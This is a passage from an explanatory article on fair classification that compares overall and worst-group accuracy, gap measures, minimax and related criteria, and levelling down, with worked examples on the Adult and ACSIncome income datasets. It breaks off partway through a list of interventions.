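# Trading overall accuracy against worst-group accuracy in fair classifiers, and comparing the methods on income data

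## One classifier, several groups: what has to be decided

A classifier is a rule for sorting cases into categories, which a computer usually works out from past examples. Lenders, for example, use classifiers to separate applicants who will probably repay from those who probably will not. A classifier that sorts people is seldom equally accurate for everyone. Its predictions may be right for nine in ten members of one demographic group and only seven in ten of another. *Overall accuracy* is the share of correct predictions across all people, *group accuracy* is the same share within one group, and *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest group accuracy. Much research on fair classification concerns how far a developer can raise worst-group accuracy and how much overall accuracy falls as a result.

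The usual test case is predicting income. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) is a dataset of 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced a larger and newer version of the task, ACSIncome, with 1,664,500 records for 2018. An *Adult* record has fourteen entries besides income, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours, marital status, race and sex. An invented example is a divorced woman of 38 with a bachelor's degree who works 45 hours a week in sales. The classifier receives these entries and returns a yes or a no.

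The entries given to the classifier are the *features*. The true answer is the *label*, and "above $50,000" is the positive label. Most classifiers first compute a *score*, an estimate of the probability that the label is positive, and then compare it with a *threshold*. If the saleswoman's score is 0.43 and the threshold is 0.5, the prediction is no. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification* (2023), a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, that a threshold of one half produces the fewest mistakes if the score is the true probability. Another threshold makes sense when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. They imagine a lender who loses six times as much on a bad loan as a good loan brings in. If the profit on a good loan counts as 1, a loan with probability *p* of repayment earns *p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average. That is positive only if *p* exceeds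 6/7, so this lender should set the threshold at about 0.86.

The scoring rule is learned from *training data*, records whose labels the developer already knows. A learning algorithm searches a family of models for the one with the lowest average loss on these records. The loss is a penalty for each wrong prediction (in the simplest case, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise). This method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and using it alone produces the *unconstrained model*.

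A model can fit chance patterns in its training records, so its accuracy on those records can overstate how well it will do on new ones. Developers therefore hold back two more sets of records. They use *validation data* to choose between candidate models and settings, and *test data* only for the final measurement. According to an open textbook from Runestone Academy, a developer can pick the wrong model without noticing if the validation data represent the population badly or the chosen measure does not reveal differences between groups.

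Accuracy alone can also mislead. Ding and colleagues report that on ACSIncome, a rule that predicts no one has a high income is right 63.1% of the time. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, reaches 77.1%, and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, reach 79.7%. The constant rule's accuracy looks respectable beside these, but its *true-positive rate*, the share of actual high earners for whom a classifier predicts a high income, is zero. The *false-positive rate* is the share of everyone else for whom the classifier predicts a high income.

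The *protected attribute* is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as race or sex. Deleting it from the features seldom removes its influence. In *Adult*, the family relationship column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", which strongly indicate the sex of many married people. Barocas and colleagues point out that even without such an obvious substitute, many features that each correlate only slightly with the group can together predict it well.

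Groups also differ in *base rate*, the share of members whose true label is positive. In 1994 an income of $50,000 stood at the 76th percentile for the whole population and at the 89th for women, according to Ding and colleagues, which puts the base rates near 24% and 11%. This affects accuracy directly, because a group with base rate *b* has

accuracy = *b* × (true-positive rate) + (1 − *b*) × (1 − false-positive rate).

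Suppose a classifier has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5% in each of two groups. If the base rate of high earners is 10% in one group and 30% in the other, the classifier's accuracy is 91.5% in the first and 84.5% in the second. High earners are equally likely to be misclassified in either group, and the same is true of low earners, but the group accuracies differ by seven percentage points.

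### Why overall accuracy hides a small group

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, write *p*ₖ for the share of the records that belong to group *k*. Multiply each group's size by its error rate, add up the mistakes and divide by the total number of records, and the result is the overall error rate. The same holds for accuracy. With *A*ₖ for the accuracy in group *k*,

overall accuracy = *p*₁*A*₁ + *p*₂*A*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*A*ₖ.

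The formula requires only that each person belong to exactly one group. The groups can be races, sexes, or combinations of the two, but not races and sexes in the same list, because a Black woman would then be counted twice.

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) gives the example of a hospital algorithm that correctly diagnoses 90% of "Blue" patients and 50% of "Red" ones. If the groups are the same size, overall accuracy is 70%, low enough to suggest a problem. If only one patient in twenty is Red, overall accuracy is 88%, and one point of Blue accuracy changes it as much as nineteen points of Red accuracy. Raising Red accuracy from 50% to 60% would then add half a point to the total, and a loss of little more than half a point among Blue patients would cancel that gain.

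Empirical risk minimization (ERM) trains a model to minimize average error over the training data. If the best prediction rule differs between two groups and a single model cannot follow both, the model with the lowest average error is close to the larger group's rule. The worst-off group need not be small, and a model can be very accurate on a small group. But when it does badly on a small group, the average error changes little.

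### The Pareto frontier

Every model that a developer could train can be plotted as a dot on a chart, with overall accuracy on the horizontal axis and worst-group accuracy on the vertical axis. No dot lies above the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, because overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. A model on the diagonal has the same accuracy in every group. If training has gone well, the unconstrained model is the dot farthest to the right. The highest dot is the goal of *minimax fairness*, which means making the largest group error as small as possible.

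Suppose the hospital, with its one Red patient in twenty, can choose between five models (the figures for B to E are invented):

| Model | Blue accuracy | Red accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 88.0% |
| B | 88% | 62% | 86.7% |
| C | 86% | 60% | 84.7% |
| D | 80% | 66% | 79.3% |
| E | 62% | 62% | 62.0% |

Model B is better than C on both measures, so the hospital has no reason to use C. It has to choose between A, B and D, since each improvement on one measure brings a loss on the other. These three form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of achievable models that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse on another. The trade-off changes along the frontier. Moving from A to B raises accuracy for Red patients by twelve points and lowers overall accuracy by 1.3, while moving from B to D raises accuracy for Red patients by four more points and lowers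 overall accuracy by 7.4. Whether to take that second step is a question of values. If a single model were best on both measures, the frontier would contain only that model and there would be no trade-off.

Model E has no *accuracy gap* (the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy). But it is no more accurate than B for Red patients, and much less accurate for Blue ones. This is called *levelling down*, and it appears on the chart as a move straight to the left.

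*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) draws the frontier differently, with one axis for each group's risk (its average loss). One model dominates another if no group does worse under it and at least one does better, and the frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates. The paper describes these models as doing "no unnecessary harm". Similarly, if a model is on the frontier of overall and worst-group accuracy, no other model is more accurate for one group and less accurate for none. Any such alternative would have higher overall accuracy and at least the same worst-group accuracy, so the original model would not be on the frontier.

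They also proved that, under certain convexity conditions, every model on their frontier minimises some weighted sum of the group risks. ERM uses the group sizes as the weights. Other weights lead to other points on the frontier, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the group sizes.

Plotting the accuracy gap on the vertical axis can change which models count as efficient. Liang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of designer. From the table, a utilitarian designer, who minimises total error, would choose A; a Rawlsian, who minimises the larger of the two group errors, would choose D; and an egalitarian, who minimises the difference between the group errors, would choose E, although both groups do worse under E than under D. Liang and colleagues show that a concern for fairness can justify such a choice only for some kinds of input data.

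How close a developer can get to the frontier depends partly on the method and the data. In theory, according to *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), the frontier's position depends on the population, the decision-maker's values and the fairness measure, not on the technical design of the algorithm. Particular methods can still fall short of it. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) tracked models on three classification tasks under an increasing penalty for unfairness, and in all three the models moved well away from the frontier of group losses. Limited data are another obstacle. Liang and colleagues assume that the designer knows the population exactly, but *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) drops that assumption and relates the resulting losses to the number of records from each group.

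### Where the field came from

Psychometricians debated similar criteria for educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and computer scientists later rediscovered them. Early work in data mining introduced a measure of discrimination for rule-based classifiers and tried it on 1,000 credit records, according to *Fairness Constraints* (2015). In *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), Kamiran and Calders proposed a way to learn unbiased models from biased data. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, published the same year, they and Pechenizkiy looked for accurate models whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. It is the earliest fairness paper using *Adult* that Ding and colleagues know of.

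Error rates became a central concern in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica criticised COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for having false-positive rates that differed by race. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score corresponded to the same risk in every group. Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, then proved versions of the result that an imperfect classifier cannot in general meet both standards when base rates differ. Martinez and colleagues applied the minimax aim to group fairness in 2020, and Diana and colleagues followed with algorithms that provably converge. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) judges each group by its improvement over a baseline model, which under a mild condition ensures that no group is worse off than under the baseline.

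### Three places to intervene, and the order of the work

A developer who is unhappy with the unconstrained model can change the data, the training or the decisions. Changing the data, or *pre-processing*, leaves the choice of learning algorithm open. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, for instance, Kamiran and Calders (2011) relabelled, reweighted or resampled the training records and then trained ordinary classifiers on them. They left the test records unchanged, so their results reflect performance on the original population.

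Barocas and colleagues write that changing the training itself can give the best results, because the fairness criterion is part of the optimisation, but the developer needs the raw data and control of the training process. Changing the decisions, or *postprocessing*, works even on a finished model from an outside supplier, usually through a separate threshold for each group. Many people object to separate thresholds, since two applicants with the same score can receive different answers because of their race or sex.

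The developer chooses among these fairly late in the work. The measure has to be chosen first, because model E has the smallest accuracy gap but the lowest overall accuracy. The developer then chooses the data, since the group that is worst off in one dataset may not be in another, and tunes an unconstrained model well to serve as the baseline. Without that baseline, a fairness method may seem to raise both overall and worst-group accuracy when ordinary tuning would have done the same. After the intervention, the developer compares the candidates using the same test records, groups and measure. The developer then has to judge whether the differences are larger than chance would produce, and whether a result on census incomes holds for the lender or employer who wants to rely on it.

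## Choosing the measure: the gap between groups or the accuracy of the worst-off group

Developers measure how a classifier treats groups either by the gap between them or by the accuracy of the worst-off group. A change to the classifier can improve one measure and worsen the other. For example, if accuracy rises for every group but rises most for the better-off group, the worst-off group does better but the gap widens.

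### Gaps between groups

Each common gap measure compares one or two rates across the groups. Write *Y* for the true label (1 for a high income, 0 otherwise), *Ŷ* for the prediction and *G* for the person's group. Four rates describe the classifier's results in group *k*:

- the selection rate, *s*ₖ = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = *k*), which is the share of the group predicted positive
- the true-positive rate, *t*ₖ = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *k*)
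- the false-positive rate, *f*ₖ = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *k*)
- the accuracy, *A*ₖ = Pr(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *G* = *k*)

The gaps are differences between the highest and lowest values over all groups:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | max *s*ₖ − min *s*ₖ |
| Equal opportunity gap | max *t*ₖ − min *t*ₖ |
| Equalised odds gap | the larger of max *t*ₖ − min *t*ₖ and max *f*ₖ − min *f*ₖ |
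| Accuracy gap | max *A*ₖ − min *A*ₖ |

A classifier can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. In the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 10% and 30%, the classifier had the same true-positive rate (60%) and false-positive rate (5%) in both, so its equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps are zero. But its accuracy gap is seven points, and its demographic parity gap is eleven points because it predicts a high income for 10.5% of one group and 21.5% of the other.

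A group's selection rate is *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*, where *b* is its base rate, *t* its true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate. If two groups have the same *t* and *f*, as equalised odds requires, their selection rates differ by (*b*₁ − *b*₂)(*t* − *f*). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or *t* = *f*, in which case the predictions carry no information about the label. So when base rates differ, no useful classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds. Even a perfect classifier then fails demographic parity, because its selection rates equal the base rates.

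At the other extreme, a rule that predicts a low income for everyone has a gap of zero on the first three measures. A small gap therefore means little without a measure of accuracy.

Which gap matters depends on how a prediction affects the person. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, compare a model that selects job applicants for interview with one that selects patients for preventive treatment. They assume that every applicant benefits from an interview. The hiring model learns from current employees' appraisal scores, which are systematically wrong if managers have underrated one group. Equal error rates measured against those scores would not give equally able people equal chances. Under these conditions, there is a reasonable case for demographic parity.

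Suppose a model diagnoses a disease, and the treatment has such severe side effects that it helps only people who would become ill. If the disease is equally common in two groups but more often symptomless in one, the model may find fewer cases there. Demographic parity would then require more diagnoses in that group, although nobody could tell which of its members needed them. If instead one group falls ill more often because it has poor access to nutritious food, demographic parity would require fewer diagnoses in that group, and some of its sick members would go untreated. Equalised odds suits this kind of decision better, provided the labels are sound. Weerts and colleagues add that it still gives false positives and false negatives the same weight, which may be wrong in a given case.

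Accuracy depends on the labels too. Martinez and colleagues limit their minimax method to problems where discrimination has not affected the training labels.

### The accuracy of the worst-off group

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, treat low disparity and high worst-group accuracy as two separate goals that research on fairness and robustness shares, often without stating them. For a model *h*, let *ε*ₖ(*h*) be its error rate in group *k*, which is 1 minus the group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is then

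min *A*ₖ = 1 − max *ε*ₖ(*h*),

and the minimax objective is to find the model *h*\* with the smallest possible value of max *ε*ₖ(*h*). Diana and colleagues also allow randomised models, which pick one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. The group error of such a model is its expected error. Their algorithms for reaching the minimax solution belong to a later step.

In an invented example, group A is 80% of the population and group B is 20%. No available model is right more than 78% of the time on group B. A developer has four classifiers to choose from:

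| Classifier | Group A | Group B | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 88% | 74% | 85.2% | 74% | 14 points |
| Minimax | 84% | 78% | 82.8% | 78% | 6 points |
| Equalised | 78% | 78% | 78.0% | 78% | 0 |
| Badly equalised | 76% | 76% | 76.0% | 76% | 0 |

The table lists the classifiers from highest to lowest overall accuracy. The minimax and equalised classifiers tie for the highest worst-group accuracy, followed by the badly equalised classifier and then the unconstrained one. The equalised and badly equalised classifiers tie for the smallest accuracy gap, followed by the minimax classifier and then the unconstrained one.

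A developer who looked only at the gap would have no reason to prefer 78% accuracy for everyone to 76% for everyone. If they looked only at worst-group accuracy, they would have no reason to prefer the minimax classifier to the equalised one, even though the minimax classifier is six points more accurate for group A and equally accurate for group B. Overall accuracy breaks both ties correctly, which is one reason to report it next to any fairness measure.

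The accuracies in the table do not determine the other three gaps. Suppose the base rate is 40% in group A and 30% in group B. The equalised classifier could have a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 20% in group A, and 50% and 10% in group B. Both groups would then have an accuracy of 78%, but the classifier would miss a quarter of the high earners in group A and half of those in group B, so the equalised odds gap would be 25 points. The demographic parity gap would be 20 points, because the classifier would predict a high income for 42% of group A and 22% of group B.

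### Why equal errors cannot beat minimax

The equalised classifier does no better than the minimax one for either group. Diana et al. and Martinez et al. both point out that this is true in general. The proof takes three steps.

1. Let *h*\* be a minimax model and *m* its largest group error. Then *ε*ₖ(*h*\*) ≤ *m* for every group *k*.
2. Let *h*ᴱ be any available model with the same error *e* in every group. Its largest group error is also *e*.
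3. Since *h*\* has the smallest largest error of all available models, and *h*ᴱ is one of them, *m* ≤ *e*. Therefore *ε*ₖ(*h*\*) ≤ *m* ≤ *e* for every *k*.

So every group does at least as well under the minimax model. If some group's error is below *m*, that group does strictly better, and a developer can equalise the errors only by adding unnecessary mistakes for that group.

Martinez and colleagues describe a way to do this. The developer first finds the minimax model and then raises the error of each better-off group to *m*. No other model with equal errors has a lower error for any group. In the example, the developer could reverse the predictions for a random 9% of group A, which would lower its accuracy from 84% to 78%. The operation is hard to defend when described this way, but Martinez and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers, who may have reasons to insist on equality.

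The result only compares minimax models with equal-error models. A minimax model can still be worse for some groups than the unconstrained one, as in the example, where group A loses four points. The proof also requires both models to come from the same family and the measure of error to stay the same throughout, so a model that minimises the largest error rate may do worse on false negatives than one trained to equalise them across groups. The proof assumes exact solutions, too. If an algorithm finds a model whose largest error is within 0.01 of the best possible, a group can do worse than under an equal-error model, but by no more than 0.01. A model that is minimax on the training records may not be minimax on new ones.

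### Breaking ties

Martinez and colleagues avoid the tie between the minimax and equalised classifiers by searching only the Pareto frontier of group risks and choosing the model whose highest group risk is lowest. The equalised classifier is not on the frontier because the minimax classifier is better for group A and no worse for group B.

With two groups, the frontier model with the smallest gap is also the minimax model. One group's risk can fall along the frontier only if the other's rises, so the gap narrows as the worse-off group improves. With three groups, the model with the smallest gap may not be the minimax model. Suppose one model has group errors of 10%, 30% and 28%, and another has 20%, 32% and 20%. Both can be on the frontier, because the first two groups do better under the first model and the third does better under the second. The second model has the smaller gap (12 points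 against 20) but the larger worst-group error (32% against 30%).

Diana and colleagues break ties by overall accuracy. They set a limit *γ* on the error of every group and, among the models that respect it, look for the one with the lowest overall error:

minimise *ε*(*h*) subject to *ε*ₖ(*h*) ≤ *γ* for every group *k*.

When *γ* is 22%, only the minimax and equalised classifiers in the example qualify, and the minimax one has the higher overall accuracy. When *γ* is 26%, all four qualify, and the unconstrained classifier has the highest overall accuracy. A developer can trace the trade-off by trying values in between, and Diana and colleagues note that a small increase in *γ* sometimes allows a large fall in overall error.

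Breaking ties by overall accuracy favours large groups, however. Suppose three groups make up 10%, 10% and 80% of the population, and two models have the same worst-group error:

| Model | First group's error | Second group's error | Third group's error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14.6% |
| Q | 30% | 28% | 10% | 13.8% |

Q has a lower overall error than P, but it raises the second group's error by eight points to lower the largest group's by two. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, object that anyone who chooses Q stops protecting the other disadvantaged groups once the worst-off group's error is as low as possible. Their *lexicographic* rule selects P. It first minimises the highest group error, then the second-highest among the models that achieve that minimum, and so on.

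Small estimation errors can greatly change the outcome of the lexicographic rule. Diana and colleagues show this with two classifiers and three groups. The first classifier has group errors of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the second has, say, 51%, 0% and 50%. Under the exact rule, only the first is acceptable. But if the developer's estimate of the lowest possible worst-group error is half a point too high, an equal random mixture of the two classifiers also becomes acceptable. The mixture's group errors are 50.5%, 25% and 25%, so the half-point mistake can raise the third group's error by 25 points. Diana and colleagues therefore allow for such mistakes in their definition.

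### Measuring each group against what it could achieve

Some groups are harder to predict than others, whatever the model. For two standard losses, and with unlimited data, Martinez and colleagues split each group's risk into a part that no model could remove and a part that arises because the groups have to share a model. Worst-group accuracy reflects both parts, so a developer who maximizes it may sacrifice a lot of accuracy in other groups to gain a fraction of a point in a group that is already close to its limit.

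*Regret* removes the unavoidable part. Let *R*ₖ(*h*) be the risk of model *h* in group *k*, and *R*ₖ(best) the lowest risk any available model achieves there. The regret is

*R*ₖ(*h*) − *R*ₖ(best),

and minimax regret means making the largest regret as small as possible. *Maximin Relative Improvement* goes a step further and divides by what the group could have gained. With *R*ₖ(base) for the risk of a simple baseline, such as predicting the same value for everyone, a group's relative improvement is

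(*R*ₖ(base) − *R*ₖ(*h*)) / (*R*ₖ(base) − *R*ₖ(best)).

A group's relative improvement is 100% if the group does as well as it possibly could, 0% if it does no better than under the baseline, and negative if it does worse. The aim is to make the smallest of any group's relative improvements as large as possible.

Assume that 88% is the best any model does on group A, and that the baseline predicts a low income for everyone. With base rates of 40% and 30%, the baseline is right for 60% of group A and 70% of group B. The four classifiers then compare as follows:

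| Classifier | Regret, A | Regret, B | Relative improvement, A | Relative improvement, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0 points | 4 points | 100% | 50% |
| Minimax | 4 points | 0 points | 86% | 100% |
| Equalised | 10 points | 0 points | 64% | 100% |
| Badly equalised | 12 points | 2 points | 57% | 75% |

The unconstrained and minimax classifiers tie on largest regret, because each leaves one group four points short of its best accuracy. Ranking by smallest relative improvement puts the minimax classifier first and the unconstrained one last. The four points that group B loses under the unconstrained classifier are half of the eight it could gain over the baseline, while the four that group A loses under the minimax classifier are a seventh of its possible gain.

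*Maximin Relative Improvement* gives a real example, predicting the income of full-time workers in North Dakota from age alone with data from the American Community Survey. Age could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. The minimax-regret model captured 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but its score for white workers was −74%, meaning its predictions for them were worse than the baseline's. The maximin model captured 57% for both groups. Across 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping, the possible improvement was roughly equal between the groups in only 27%.

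For two groups, the paper proves that relative improvement is the only criterion with all four of these properties: it wastes no possible gain, it treats groups alike, it does not depend on the scale of the loss, and adding models to choose from never harms a group if the other group's best result stays the same. Minimax regret lacks the last two.

Both measures require an estimate of the best result for each group, which is hard to obtain for a small group. They also take the available features as given. If those features predict income poorly for one group, its best achievable accuracy is low, and a model can reach a relative improvement of 100% for that group and still be wrong very often. Worst-group accuracy would still be low, which might prompt the developer to collect better data.

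### Levelling down, and the case for parity

Replacing the minimax classifier with the equalised one is a clear case of levelling down, since the gap closes and neither group gains. Replacing the unconstrained classifier with the equalised one is a less clear case, because group B gains four points. But group A loses ten points, when a loss of four would have been enough to achieve that gain. A developer who compares a fair model only with the unconstrained one will therefore miss some of the unnecessary loss in accuracy.

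The idea comes from political philosophy. Temkin writes in *Egalitarianism Defended* that Derek Parfit named the "levelling down objection" in a 1991 lecture, although opponents of egalitarianism had long used the argument. The objection is that if equality is valuable in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect even when nobody gains, which many people find absurd.

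*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticises fair classification because most researchers in the field take fairness to mean smaller gaps between groups with as little loss of accuracy as possible. By that definition, closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off ("levelling down") counts as success. In cancer screening, this can harm patients. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. If a developer closes the gap by lowering the first figure to 70%, the model will miss 200 more cancers among every 1,000 patients with the disease in that group and find no more in the other.

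Their alternative is to set a minimum standard for every group. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, write this as minimising the overall loss subject to *H*ₖ ≤ *h* for all *k*, where *H*ₖ is the harm in group *k* and *h* is the limit. This has the same form as the relaxed minimax problem, but the harm can be something other than inaccuracy, such as the share of cancers missed. For example, a hospital could require the model to detect at least 85% of cancers in each group. It might meet that standard by lowering the threshold in the worse-off group and accepting more false alarms there, while the other group stays at 90%.

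Levelling down also occurs in practice. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes an equalised-odds correction that lowered results by a similar amount in every group, and *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom". *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates an online advertising platform that must show important ads equally to men and women. When competition between advertisers affected the two groups very differently, the platform's best response was to show fewer of these ads to men and no more to women. A requirement to keep the total number of ads constant prevented this. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found no such requirement in the legal settlement that covers Meta's system. The system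 reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

The objection is much weaker when the number of people selected is fixed. If an employer has 100 interview slots, a slot that one group loses can go to someone in another group. Goethals and colleagues prove that under such a limit, making the worst-off group as well off as possible leads to equal harm in every group. Their proof assumes that a group's harm always falls when more of its members are selected. If the harms were unequal, the employer could move a few slots from a better-off group to the worst-off one to reduce the largest harm. The best allocation must therefore harm every group equally. It must also use every slot, because a spare slot could go to the worst-off group.

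Suppose two groups each have 100 qualified applicants, and 100 slots go to 70 from the first group and 30 from the second. The shares of qualified applicants who miss out are then 30% and 70%. Moving 20 slots to the second group makes both shares 50%. This is redistribution rather than levelling down, because the second group gains as many slots as the first loses. Leaving 40 of the first group's slots empty would also equalise the shares, at 70%, but it would be levelling down because the second group would gain nothing.

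The same reasoning applies to burdens. If a tax office must inspect a fixed number of returns, sparing honest taxpayers in one group means inspecting more people in another, and parity in false-positive rates divides the burden equally. Parity can also be justified when the value of a good depends on who else has it. *Priority and Position* gives the example of the opera singer Maria Callas, who demanded a dollar more than the next-highest-paid singer in any company, so another singer could rise in that ranking only if Callas fell.

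The argument from scarcity supports equal selection rates or equal true-positive rates, but not equal accuracy, because nobody can take correct predictions from group A and give them to group B. Scarcity also does not always justify equal shares. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) considers a supply of food or medicine that can sustain some people but not all, where equal portions might save no one.

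It can also be unclear whether the total being distributed is fixed. Weerts and colleagues assume in their lending example that the lender faces no direct limit on the number of loans, while Goethals and colleagues reply in effect that a bank's funds are limited in any given period. Predicting census incomes distributes nothing, so there is little reason to close the accuracy gap if doing so harms the worst-off group or helps no one. For that task, worst-group accuracy together with overall accuracy is a better guide than the gap.

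Some defenders of parity do not rely on scarcity. They hold that a public body owes every group the same standard of treatment, so a group with a higher error rate is wronged even if equalizing the rates would make no one better off. This position is coherent, but someone still has to weigh the value of equality against the missed cancers.

### Which people make up a group

Two studies can both report worst-group accuracy and mean different things by it. Most of the figures above treat a group as everyone who shares an attribute, such as all women. Other researchers combine the attribute with the label, so that high-earning women are one group and low-earning women another. In a group whose members are all high earners, every correct prediction is a true positive. The accuracy of the group is therefore the true-positive rate for women. Among low-earning women it is 1 minus the false-positive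 rate. With groups defined in this way,

worst-group accuracy = the smallest of all the values *t*ₖ and 1 − *f*ₖ.

The equalised classifier is correct for 75% of high-income and 80% of low-income people in group A, and for 50% and 90% in group B. Its worst-group accuracy is 78% if the attribute alone defines the groups, but 50% if the attribute and label together define them. For the rule that predicts a low income for everyone, worst-group accuracy falls from 60% to zero. Each group's accuracy is a weighted average of its two label-specific accuracies, so splitting by label can never raise worst-group accuracy and usually lowers it.

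The choice also changes what counts as an improvement. High earners are a minority in the income data, and an unconstrained model tends to miss many of them. The worst-off attribute-and-label group is therefore likely to be the high earners of some demographic group. A developer can raise that group's accuracy by lowering the threshold for everybody, so the gain may reflect a better balance between high and low earners and have little to do with race or sex. Martinez and colleagues suggest using their method with the outcomes as the groups, to reduce errors on rare labels. A developer also cannot set a separate threshold for high-earning women, because the true label is never known when the model makes its prediction, even if the applicant's sex is.

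Researchers also have to decide whether to define groups by one attribute at a time (single-axis) or by several at once (intersectional). Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate for white men and Black women and 70% accurate for white women and Black men, and the four groups are the same size. Its accuracy is then 80% for men, women, white people and Black people, so a single-axis analysis finds no gap. An intersectional analysis finds a gap of 20 points and a worst-group accuracy of 70%. Gardner and colleagues use intersectional groups on both *Adult* and ACSIncome, with two categories each for race and sex, which gives four non-overlapping groups.

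A developer can choose more than one of these. The minimax algorithms of Diana and colleagues accept overlapping groups, so the list can include women, Black people and Black women. In a longer list, some groups will be small, and their measured accuracy will be less reliable. Published figures are comparable only if they are based on the same list.

Some developers care about only one kind of error, for instance because a false positive leads to an unjustified investigation. They might then want to minimise the highest false-positive rate of any group. But as Diana and colleagues note, a useless model that always predicts the negative label achieves this, because it has no false positives in any group. Always predicting the positive label does the same for false negatives. Developers can avoid this problem by minimising overall error while limiting the false-positive rate in every group,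 for example to at most 5%. Always predicting the negative label also meets that limit, but it won't be selected if another model meets the limit with fewer errors overall.

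## Choosing the income data, and finding out who is worst off in it

A developer has to find out which group has the lowest accuracy before trying to raise it. Which group that is depends on the dataset and on where its creators drew the line between high and low incomes. On *Adult*, predictions are more accurate for women than for men, and more accurate for Black people than for everyone else.

### *Adult* and its $50,000 cut-off

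Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed more than 500 articles on algorithmic fairness and found that 118 used *Adult* and 81 used COMPAS, the second most popular dataset. They doubt that the most popular datasets make good general-purpose tests, partly because the prediction tasks are contrived and the data are noisy and old.

Each record in *Adult* describes someone who answered the March 1994 Current Population Survey, a survey of US households. The dataset's documentation mentions only a "1994 Census database", so Ding and colleagues had to work out the exact source. They compared each column in *Adult* with more than 400 survey variables, looking for one that agreed on every row. They found exact matches for 13 of the 15 columns and a very close match for country of origin. They left out the remaining column, a survey weight that the Census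 Bureau calculates to make the sample representative of the population. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows and gives each person's income in dollars, whereas *Adult* records only whether it is above $50,000.

The $50,000 cut-off was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. Only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned more than the cut-off, so a rule that predicts a low income for everyone would be right for about 88% of Black people and 89% of women. Ding and colleagues report that logistic regression on *Adult* is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women.

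Men's accuracy follows from these figures and the group sizes. Women make up about a third of the records, so

85% ≈ ⅓ × 92.7% + ⅔ × (men's accuracy),

which gives about 81% for men, more than eleven points below women. The difference by race is smaller. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, classed 14.6% of the people in their *Adult* test data as non-white. If Black people are no more than that share of the records, the accuracy for everyone else must be between 83.9% and 85%.

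Most of the difference between women and men comes from their base rates:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 11% | about 30% |
| Accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone | 89% | about 70% |
| Accuracy of logistic regression | 92.7% | about 81% |
| Share of the constant rule's errors that logistic regression removes | about 34% | about 38% |

Logistic regression improves on the constant rule by a similar proportion for both sexes. Women's accuracy is higher mainly because so few of them earned more than $50,000 that guessing "no" was nearly always right.

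A classifier can also be highly accurate on a group with few high earners while misclassifying many of them. On the reconstructed data, Ding and colleagues' boosted trees identified 58.0% of white high earners but only 46.5% of Black ones. Missed high earners lower a group's accuracy by its base rate times the share missed. For Black people that is 12% × 53.5%, or 6.4 points. If the base rate for white people is about 25%, their loss is 25% × 42%, or 10.5 points. The model misses a larger share of Black high earners, but these errors lower accuracy less because high earners make up a smaller share of the group.

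So the group with the lowest accuracy on *Adult* is not the socially disadvantaged one. Ding and colleagues call this atypical, since models often perform worse for historically disadvantaged groups. If a developer defines groups by sex and uses minimax training to raise worst-group accuracy, the training will prioritize predictions for men, and predictions for women may get worse as a result. A developer who is worried that the model overlooks successful women or Black people should look at true-positive rates, or define groups by attribute and label together. Reporting both accuracy and the true-positive rate for every group shows when the two measures identify different groups as worst off.

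### What happens when the cut-off moves

Because the reconstruction includes incomes in dollars, Ding and colleagues could repeat the prediction task with cut-offs from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each one they trained boosted trees on 32,094 records and tested them on 13,755. They then applied three interventions:

- learning fair representations (LFR), which re-encodes the records before training so that they reveal less about the group
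- a reductions method, which imposes a fairness constraint during training
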